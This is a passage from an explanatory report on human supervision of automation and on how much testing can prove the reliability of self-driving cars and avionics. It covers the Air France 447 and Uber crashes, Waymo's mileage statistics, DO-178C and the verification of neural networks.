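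People can also believe a machine when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. They may overlook a problem because no alarm sounded, or follow the machine's advice when their instruments show it is wrong. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students with a usually reliable aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without an aid responded to 97% of the same events.

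In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to resume the task by hand (−0.34). The second correlation was much stronger, at −0.90, in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. This suggests keeping people involved in choosing, but the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments. Rank correlations also can't show how large the losses were, and most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree.

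Research on drivers is also divided. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe some studies in which drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, but they call the findings mixed. Some studies found that supervising the car took as much mental effort as driving it.

### Air France 447

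The loss of Air France 447 is the best-known case of a crew failing to take over from the autopilot. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet on June 1, 2009. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, describes the sequence of events in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

At about 2:02 a.m. the captain left the cockpit to the two copilots. At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The copilot who was flying made "a sharp nose-up input", according to investigators quoted in AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

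Neither copilot connected the missing airspeed readings with the procedure for that fault, and neither recognised the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already stalled. It hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the first fault, killing all 228 people on board.

Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. Autopilots fly nearly all of a long cruise, and the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. They also had to diagnose the fault with no time to prepare. The aircraft's design made this harder, because the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose. But the investigators studied 13 other flights on which A330s or the similar A340s lost speed readings in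 cruise, and all 13 crews kept control. The automation could not keep flying without airspeed data, so a pilotless A330 would have needed a different design to survive.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo was driving itself at 45 mph with one employee behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was more than 100 yards away. The software first classified her as a vehicle and then changed its classification several times, Fortune (2019) reports. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never predicted her path correctly.

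The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. Uber had designed it not to brake hard at that point and to rely on the operator instead. The company had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking. The operator was looking down at her phone and looked up about a second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

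The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, less than the half hour in Bainbridge's account. The operator had been looking at her phone throughout the trip, so her attention had not worn out from watching the road. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. A second employee might have noticed, but Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one five months earlier, according to Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019).

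Uber later told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The company could install that software in every car in its fleet, but supervision would remain weak wherever one person had to watch a car that rarely needed help.

### Crash rates with partial automation

Owners of cars with partial automation (Level 2) have to watch the road as Uber's paid operator did, often for years. Automatic emergency braking reverses the roles, since the person drives and the system brakes only when a crash is close.

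The Highway Loss Data Institute, an IIHS affiliate, compared insurance claims for cars with different equipment. Collision warning and emergency braking reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 8% for Nissan Rogues and 13% for BMWs and Minis (IIHS, 2024). Adding partial automation brought no further significant reduction for either group. But claims data do not show what kind of road a crash happened on, and many claims come from low-speed collisions that these systems are not meant to prevent.

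*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) therefore counted only the types of crash that partial automation might prevent, using police records from 17 states. These are the results for Nissan Rogues that ran into the vehicle ahead.

| Equipment | Crash rate compared with unequipped Rogues |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | −49% |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | −54% |
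| ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation | −62% |

The last step, from 54% to 62%, looks like a further reduction of about a sixth. But Cicchino found the same apparent benefit on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use ProPILOT. The differences were largest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have better headlights, which may explain part of the gap. BMW's system had no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane. An earlier study of General Motors' Super Cruise on highways, which Cicchino cites, also found no meaningful difference in crash risk.

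Cicchino's and HLDI's data don't show whether the automation was on during a crash, so their studies compare cars that have it with cars that don't. The results are good evidence against a large benefit, and they show no sign of large harm. The cars date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. By contrast, systems that back up a human driver continue to show clear gains. According to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026), HLDI found that bundles of crash-avoidance features on Mazdas cut some types of insurance claim by up to 39%.

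### Two BlueCruise crashes

Newer systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera checks that they are watching the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in 2024 involving Ford's version, BlueCruise. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The car in front of the Ford had swerved around the Honda moments earlier. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

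Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it might mistake signs and bridges for cars and brake unnecessarily. Emergency braking was also unlikely to work at that speed at night. Avoiding the Honda therefore depended on the driver, who was distracted by the Ford's screen. The camera system gave an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. If half a second was enough to reset it, a driver could look away 90% of the time without an alert.

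The second crash, in Philadelphia, killed two people when a driver impaired by alcohol hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB found that the camera system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. These crashes show that a camera pointed at the driver is not enough to ensure attention. We can't tell from them whether BlueCruise raises the overall risk, because drunk and distracted people also hit stopped cars without it.

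### The people behind driverless cars

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, but remote assistants can help when needed. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their assistants, and his staff published the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Assistants generally answer a question or approve a plan, while the car's software steers, brakes and accelerates. Tesla is an exception, because its staff can take control and drive a car at up to 10 mph.

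Waymo told Markey that it had never used remote driving on public roads. Some of its American staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to clear a lane, but they had done this only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas and need only a local driving licence. Waymo put the communication delay at 250 milliseconds for overseas assistants and 150 for those in the United States. A car moving at 25 mph covers about 9 feet in 250 milliseconds. That delay would matter to someone steering the car, but it hardly matters when the car has stopped to request help.

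All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars receive help, but Waymo's staffing puts a loose upper limit on how often its cars do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars that drove more than 4 million miles a week. That staffing provides about 706,000 minutes of work a week. If each request took a minute and the staff never paused, they could answer one request for about every six miles driven. The true rate could easily be one in 60 miles or one in 600. With about 43 cars for each assistant, the staff cannot watch every car continuously.

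Waymo's cars can call a remote human assistant for help, so their crash record reflects the car and the assistant together. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the question is whether the two together are acceptably safe. That is the right test for passengers and other road users, because they are exposed to both, but it doesn't show how safe the car would be alone.

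Remote help probably accounts for little of Waymo's advantage in crashes that develop in a second or two, since an assistant could not look at the scene and reply in time. It matters more when a car has stopped at a dark traffic light or an unfamiliar obstruction. Assistants also don't have to watch constantly, the dullest part of Bainbridge's problem, because the cars request help when needed. But a car won't request help if its software makes a mistake without flagging uncertainty, and an assistant who does get a request has to understand the scene quickly. The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, yet the Waymo car in Austin followed an assistant's wrong answer and passed a stopped school bus. If companies published requests per mile, outsiders could see whether the cars need less help as the technology matures.

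### Remedies

One of Bainbridge's suggestions was that operators practice by controlling the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or by using a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point, arguing that engineers treat variation in how people work as a liability even though training, procedures and automation all depend on people's ability to adapt. Airlines can require simulator sessions, but a regulator would find it much harder to require them of every driver whose car has partial automation.

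Better displays could help people understand a failure faster. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The Air France crew had no direct display of the angle of attack, which would have been the clearest sign of the stall. But more information can confuse people, especially when many alarms sound together.

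For cars, the NTSB wants better monitoring of drivers. It recommended that Ford's system add up short glances away from the road, distinguish the road from a phone in the same line of sight, and work only with emergency braking switched on. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems and found 11 poor and none good. Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024) reports that General Motors' Super Cruise was among the better ones, with a "marginal" rating, and that the company replied that the system was meant to improve the driving experience and was not a safety feature. Monitoring can keep drivers' eyes on the road, but it does not restore skills they have lost.

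A more drastic remedy is to skip the stage of human supervision. Google's car project, now Waymo, did this after filming employees napping and putting on make-up at up to 56 mph while they tried its highway system in about 2013. It stopped developing features that relied on a driver to take over and worked instead on cars that could bring themselves to a safe stop. This avoids the stall in the model, but the machine must be able to handle every emergency in its operating domain before the public can use it, and developers still need attentive test drivers in the meantime. Carmakers that don't want to wait can keep the person driving and use the machine as a backup, as with automatic emergency braking.

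## How much testing proves reliability

A company that removes the supervising driver from its cars needs evidence that the cars are safe enough without one. The most direct evidence is a long record without a serious failure. Rarer failures require a longer record, and for deaths and air disasters it can be longer than any test programme can provide.

### The zero-failure rule

If a car has r fatal failures per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). Engineers who want to claim that the true rate is below r need a clean record so long that a car with a rate of r would be unlikely to achieve it. For confidence C, that chance has to be 1 − C:

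e^(−rn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so showing that a car fails less than r times per mile takes about 3/r miles without a failure. For a rate of one failure per million miles, that is about 3 million miles.

The 95% means that a car with a rate of exactly r would pass the test one time in 20. A car that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what engineers knew about the car beforehand.

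In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. At the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rule requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the distance falls to 64 million miles, and at 99% it rises to 422 million.

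Any large fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. One death raises the distance needed to demonstrate reliability with 95% confidence from 275 million miles to 435 million, and three deaths raise it to 711 million.

Showing that cars are better than people by a modest amount takes far longer. If h is the human death rate and λ the car's, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))²

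Here 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a car with a death rate 20% lower than human drivers', n is about 11 billion miles. Human drivers would have about 124 deaths over that distance and the car 99, and chance alone can easily move a count of 99 by ten in either direction. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

Large improvements are easier to prove. By an exact calculation, if automated cars had a death rate 80% below that of human drivers, there would be an 87% chance of showing that they were safer within 578 million miles. All these figures are based on a known, fixed human death rate. Kalra and Paddock point out that the human rate is uncertain and changes over time, so more miles are needed in practice.

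### What Waymo's mileage can prove

Waymo's cars drove about 51 million driverless miles from April to June 2026. At that pace, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But these cars are already carrying the public, so Kalra and Paddock are still right that developers cannot prove a low death rate by test driving before they open a service.

Waymo has driven more than enough miles to measure its injury crash rate. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, however rare they are. Waymo has had roughly 183 injury crashes, enough to estimate its rate to within about 14%. That margin is much smaller than its 82% advantage over the human benchmark. More driverless miles would not remove the doubt about the benchmark.

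Showing that Waymo's death rate is no higher than the 2025 national rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles would take 272 million miles without a death, and Waymo had driven 271 million. As many as three of its confirmed crashes may have been fatal. The table gives the distance needed at 95% confidence for each possible number of fatal crashes, counting each as one death. The last column uses the rougher local benchmark from the IIHS data, about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

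| Fatal crashes so far | Million miles needed, national rate | Million miles needed, local rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 | 136 |
| 1 | 431 | 216 |
| 2 | 572 | 286 |
| 3 | 705 | 352 |

If Waymo has had no more than one fatal crash, it would already have shown that it beats the local rate. If it has had three, it would need about five more months without another to show that, and just over two years to show that it beats the national rate. Until the company reports deaths separately from serious injuries, its mileage can't support a firm claim about deaths.

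### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is a much harder target. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider the limit reasonable because aircraft fleets are large and fly for decades. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that just meets the limit has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and each aircraft has many such systems.

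Under the zero-failure rule, showing that a system meets the target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Assuming two hours per flight, all fourth-generation jets together fly roughly a tenth of those hours in ten years, spread over several designs with different software.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few to estimate a rate.

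Flight-control software is hard to test partly because it handles ten or more inputs a second, and each one could cause a failure. If a system received only one input a month and testers could run each case in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would fall to 16 days. Emergency shutdown systems rarely have to act, so they are easier to test than flight controls.

Reliability growth models extrapolate from past failures to predict a program's failure rate after each correction, but engineers still have to wait for the failure that reveals each bug. Butler and Finelli applied this method to six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was corrected and on 0.08% after its sixth. On the fitted curve, each correction removed about three quarters of the remaining failures. Engineers would have to correct 23 bugs to reach the target,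 and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70.

### Independently written backups

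Another approach is to have three teams write separate programs from the same specification and combine the outputs by vote. As with voting sensors, the benefit depends on the programs failing independently. If they do, and each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs, the chance that the system fails in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

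Testing cannot feasibly establish that programs fail independently at these levels of reliability. If two of the programs fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years will probably not reveal it. At lower reliability, where experiments are possible, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every programmer, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more likely. Separate versions still improve reliability, but measuring the improvement for a particular system requires the long test that using separate versions was meant to avoid.

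A developer's track record doesn't make up for limited testing either. If n earlier products all met the target and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, if nothing else is known about it. Engineers might therefore build a system that fails only once in a billion hours and not know it until the system had been in use for a very long time.

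In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back after 20 years and found the basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so much of the doubt was now about whether the simulator and the program that checks its answers were correct. Requirements had also become tighter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit 100 times stricter than Sizewell B's two decades earlier.

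They also rejected a common reading of their work, that nobody can prove a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. If they rewrote the paper, they would give more weight to how confident engineers can be in a claim, and to the chance that a program has no faults at all. Good development practice is evidence that a program may be free of faults, but it does not establish a particular failure rate.

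### What earlier evidence adds

Bayesian inference lets engineers use what they knew before the test, which the zero-failure rule leaves out. They first state how probable each possible failure rate seemed beforehand, called the prior, and then update it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior for such rare events, and when there are few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

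In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers make only the few statements they can defend. They then search all the priors that fit those statements for the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using the same human death rate as Kalra and Paddock. In the example, developers aim to build a car 100 times safer than human drivers. Before road testing, simulation and checks of the car's safety systems make them 90% confident that they have succeeded. They now want to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

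Call the human rate p and the developers' goal ε, which is p/100. With no deaths in the test, the least favourable prior puts the 90% on a car that only just meets the goal. It puts the other 10% on a car only just worse than people, because that is the kind of unsafe car most likely to keep a clean record. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car is at least as safe as people is

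0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn))

Setting this equal to 0.95 gives

n = ln(19 × 0.1/0.9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

The same formula gives the distance for other starting points.

| Confidence before road testing that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong earlier evidence can replace three quarters of the driving that the zero-failure rule requires. But the last row shows that a developer who starts out confident enough needs no road test at all, so the result is only as good as the grounds for that confidence.

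Earlier evidence of this kind has two limits. However far the car drives, the method can't support a claim that it is better than the developers' original goal. And after a death, the earlier evidence no longer reduces the distance needed. Under the least favourable prior, a car that met the goal would then be almost perfect, with one death in 10^15 miles, the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues allow, so a death is strong evidence that the car missed the goal. Under the same assumptions, the distance needed rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, well above the 435 million that the classical calculation requires.

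### When the software changes

These calculations assume that the car stays the same. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for making automated cars easier to verify, takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the earlier mileage. On that view, a company that updates its cars every three months could almost never prove a low death rate. Even if nobody dies in three months of Waymo's driving, about 51 million miles, the mileage supports only a claim of fewer than 5.9 deaths per 100 million miles. It is enough for a claim about injury crashes, which are far more common.

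Zhao and colleagues give the old version's record partial weight, depending on how sure engineers are that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The bottom row requires more driving than the old version needed when it started from nothing, because the 90% confidence in the design applied only to the old version. The new one has to rely on the weaker belief that it is probably no worse. Beyond a certain point, more driving by the old version can make it harder to show that the new one is reliable. An extremely long clean record suggests that the old version was exceptionally good, so the new one could more easily be worse.

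*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much a car's winter driving can count as evidence of its reliability in summer, when the car and the city stay the same. Difficult situations make up 14% of its winter driving and 9% of its summer driving, so engineers are 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace only about 120 such summer situations, and further winter evidence adds less and less. Engineers also need a reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse, which a company moving from city streets to freeways may not have.

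After fixing a fault that caused a failure, engineers can start counting successes again from zero, or they can keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and David Wright that keeping the whole record is more conservative, even though starting again discards all the earlier successes.

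By the classical calculation, a car needs 3 million miles without a failure to show a rate below one failure per million miles, or 4.74 million miles in total if it fails once. The timing of that failure determines whether keeping the record or starting again requires more driving. If the car fails after 500,000 miles, it needs another 4.24 million miles if the record is kept, but only 3 million if the test starts again. If it fails after 2.5 million miles, starting again still requires 3 million miles, while keeping the record requires only 2.24 million more.

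### Starting with a small fleet

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner describe a circular problem for developers. Only large-scale use can remove the uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty is a reason not to allow large-scale use. One answer is to start with a few cars and add more if nothing goes wrong, which *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes as common practice.

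In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how fast such a fleet can grow. They calculate its confidence horizon, which is how much further the fleet can drive with, say, a 95% chance of no mishap. This is a more modest aim than determining whether the car meets its lifetime target.

The calculation starts from the engineers' confidence that the car has no fault capable of causing a mishap. If they are wrong, the worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but frequent enough to cause a mishap soon. If the engineers were 92% confident at the start, each mile without a mishap justifies driving about five more. A fleet of fixed size that has run safely for two months can therefore run for another ten months.

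A growing fleet sooner completes the amount of future driving that its safe record supports, because more cars share that driving. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the fleet's total driving grows with the square of time. The total reaches six times its past amount after √6, or about 2.45, times as long, so one safe year supports only about another year and a half.

Bishop and colleagues also simulate a fleet of five vehicles that operates safely for two years before the factory begins adding ten a month. The horizon falls to 10 months when production starts. Adding only three a month during the first year would keep it above 15 months. A regulator could use such figures to limit how fast a fleet grows.

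Predictions about far more driving than has already been done depend almost entirely on the initial confidence. Predicting a 95% chance of no mishap over as much driving as the past total requires 82% initial confidence. Making the same prediction for 100 times the past total requires about 95%, so the safe driving has added almost nothing.

The method suits a self-driving truck in a mine better than a robotaxi. The truck's task is simple enough that its safety system might be free of faults, and its owner can leave the software unchanged. City streets are more complicated, and companies keep updating their cars. A large fleet will also have mishaps even if it is acceptably safe, and in this model a single mishap destroys all the confidence. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method for road cars only in the early stage of deployment.

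In *SCSC Talk* (2022), Koopman argues that using mishap-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk, and that releasing updates in phases has the same problem. He would instead expand use in step with improvements to the safety case, the structured argument and evidence that the car is safe enough. Starting small limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt, but those people bear the risk before anyone knows how large it is.

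### When the log omits the type of failure

All these methods also depend on what companies record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that checks a car's planned moves and intervenes if one looks dangerous. The monitor can fail by intervening when a move was safe or by allowing a dangerous one, but a log may record only that it failed, not which error it made.

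Leaving out the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but it can then make a very large one. In the paper's example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, around 1,000 times as many as one who doesn't. If the assessor thinks a good monitor might never make that type of error, no number of correct decisions is enough.

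A good monitor might almost never make one type of error, so a single error of that type is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. An assessor who sees only "one failure" can't consider that possibility and regains confidence too easily, even though knowing less should make an assessor more cautious. Conservative Bayesian inference finds the least favourable conclusion only for the data and model it is given, so a vague log can lead to an overconfident claim even when every later step is cautious.

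The thousandfold gap comes from a worst-case calculation with very low assumed error rates, so it is not an estimate for any real car. Companies can remedy the problem by recording the type of each failure. Where they haven't, an assessor can repeat the calculation for every possible combination of types and use the lowest resulting confidence.

Recording the type isn't always easy. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to work out whether the car would have crashed otherwise. Salako and Muhammad also test the assumption that each decision is independent of the last. When they allow for some doubt about that assumption, confidence rises with the first correct decisions but eventually falls, because a very long run of correct decisions may only mean that the car stayed in easy conditions.

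## Verification by design, simulation and outside tests

When no test programme can cover enough distance to prove a very low failure rate, engineers look for evidence in how the system is built, or simulate rare events. Aviation has relied mainly on the first approach for its software.

### Tracing requirements to code

Aviation regulators accept DO-178C, a standard published in 2011, as a way to show that airborne software is fit to fly. Developers write down what the software must do, break each requirement into more detailed ones, and link those to the lines of code that carry them out and the tests that check them. They can then use the links to find functions that are missing and code that should not be there because it meets no requirement.

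The amount of verification work DO-178C requires depends on how much harm a software failure could do, from Level E (none) to Level A (loss of the aircraft). *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) lists 28 objectives at Level D, 57 at C, 65 at B and 66 at A for the previous edition, DO-178B. DO-178C raised the Level A total to 71.

Level A also has the strictest rule on test coverage. For every decision in the code, tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For example, if software unlocks an aircraft's thrust reversers when the wheels carry weight and either the wheels are spinning or the height is below 10 feet, four tests are enough to show this for all three conditions.

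| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Below 10 feet | Reversers unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in weight, 1 and 3 only in wheel spin, and 3 and 4 only in height. Level B requires only that the decision comes out both true and false, so tests 1 and 2 are enough. If a programmer had forgotten the height condition, those two tests would not reveal it, but test 4 would.

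Regulators associate Level C with failures that may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours and Level A with failures that may happen at most once in a billion. Rushby finds it hard to see why Level A's few extra objectives should make failures thousands of times rarer, since coverage tests do not sample real flights and so can't measure a failure rate. He favours Littlewood's explanation that careful development raises the chance that a program has no faults. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a program contains any fault, the chance that it fails on a given occasion can't be higher than 1 in 1,000.

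Following the process doesn't help if the requirements are wrong, and Rushby considers wrong requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. Boeing's requirements for MCAS on the 737 MAX allowed it to act on data from a single sensor, and tracing those requirements to the code would not have exposed the danger.

### Why learned components don't fit

A neural network that recognises pedestrians has no such requirements to trace. Engineers train it on labelled pictures because they can't write down a definition of a pedestrian that covers a child in a costume, a person in a wheelchair and someone half hidden by a parked van. As *Certified Control* points out, there is then no specification to check the network against.

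Code coverage is also not a meaningful measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds numbers and sets negative results to zero. A few pictures can exercise all of this code while testing almost nothing the network has learned. The network stores what it has learned in up to millions of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "stop for pedestrians".

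### A simple checker

One response is to leave the complex software unproven and let a simple checker override it. Proving a program correct is practical only when the program is small. *Certified Control* gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 10,000 lines of code needed about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work.

Boeing's 777 has a complex flight controller and a secondary one, based on the older 747's control rules, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. Engineers call the general version of this arrangement Simplex. They work out a recovery region, meaning all the states from which the simple controller can still keep the vehicle safe, and it takes over at the edge of that region. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the edge is its braking distance:

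v² / (2a)

Here v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration when braking. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 34 feet from 25 mph and about 137 feet from 50 mph. A short program can do this calculation.

Rushby explains why a simple checker is more useful than a second complex program. Two complex programs tend to fail together, so engineers can't multiply their failure rates. But they can multiply the main program's failure rate by the probability that the checker has any fault. If the main program fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the checker has a fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 10 million.

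The weak point for cars is perception, because the checker needs the distance to the obstacle. If it gets that distance from the main software's neural network, it inherits the network's mistakes. If it interprets the sensor data itself, it may become too complex to prove correct. For example, a laser scanner picks up reflections from snowflakes. A checker that brakes for every nearby reflection would stop the car whenever it snowed, while one that ignores scattered reflections could miss a motorcycle.

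*Certified Control* proposes that the main software should give the checker laser readings as evidence that the road is clear. The checker confirms that the readings came from the scanner, lie beyond the stopping distance and are close enough together that no obstacle above a certain size could fit between them. In a trial on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti to simulate snow, the checker had 32 lines of code and the main software had 2,162. The researchers proved the checker correct.

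The proof doesn't cover every risk to a passenger. The checker can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock, and it can miss an object that is tall but very thin. It also intervenes whenever the main software fails to supply good evidence, even on a clear road, and stopping suddenly on a freeway is itself dangerous.

### Proofs about neural networks

Engineers can prove properties of a neural network directly if its inputs have precise meanings. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its tables of advice take up about two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce them in a few megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five options: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. One rule is that the network should advise a strong right turn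 if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left.

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues checked ten such rules with a program called Reluplex. Each network has 300 artificial neurons, which pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output zero. For any given combination of zero and positive neurons, the rest of the network is simple arithmetic. But there are 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90, so the program has to rule out huge numbers of them at once.

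A network with two neurons shows how. Suppose x is between 0 and 1, and engineers want to prove that this output is never negative:

max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so a quick estimate allows an output as low as −0.5 and can't prove that the output is never negative. The program then splits the problem at x = 0.5. Below that point the second term is zero and the output is x. Above it the output is x − (x − 0.5), which is always 0.5. The output can't be negative in either case, so the proof covers every x, which no number of tests could do.

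Reluplex proved most of the rules it tried, found encounters in which some networks broke a rule, and ran out of time on others. Even a complete set of proofs would not show that two aircraft never collide, because whether they collide also depends on the advice given later and on how both aircraft move.

Newer programs handle far larger networks. In a 2022 competition, entrants answered some questions about VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Each question was only whether a tiny change to the pixels of one particular picture could change its label. Proving that a picture of a pedestrian keeps its label when slightly altered doesn't show that the network will recognise the next pedestrian. For perception, the lack of a specification is now a bigger obstacle than the size of the network.

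### Making rare events common

The designers of a simulation place the pedestrians in it themselves, so they don't need to define a pedestrian any further. The simulation only has to record whether the car hit anybody. But dangerous events are as rare in a faithful simulation as in real traffic, so engineers make them more frequent and then correct the results. This is called importance sampling. If an event has probability p on the road and q in the simulator, engineers count each crash it leads to as p/q of a crash.

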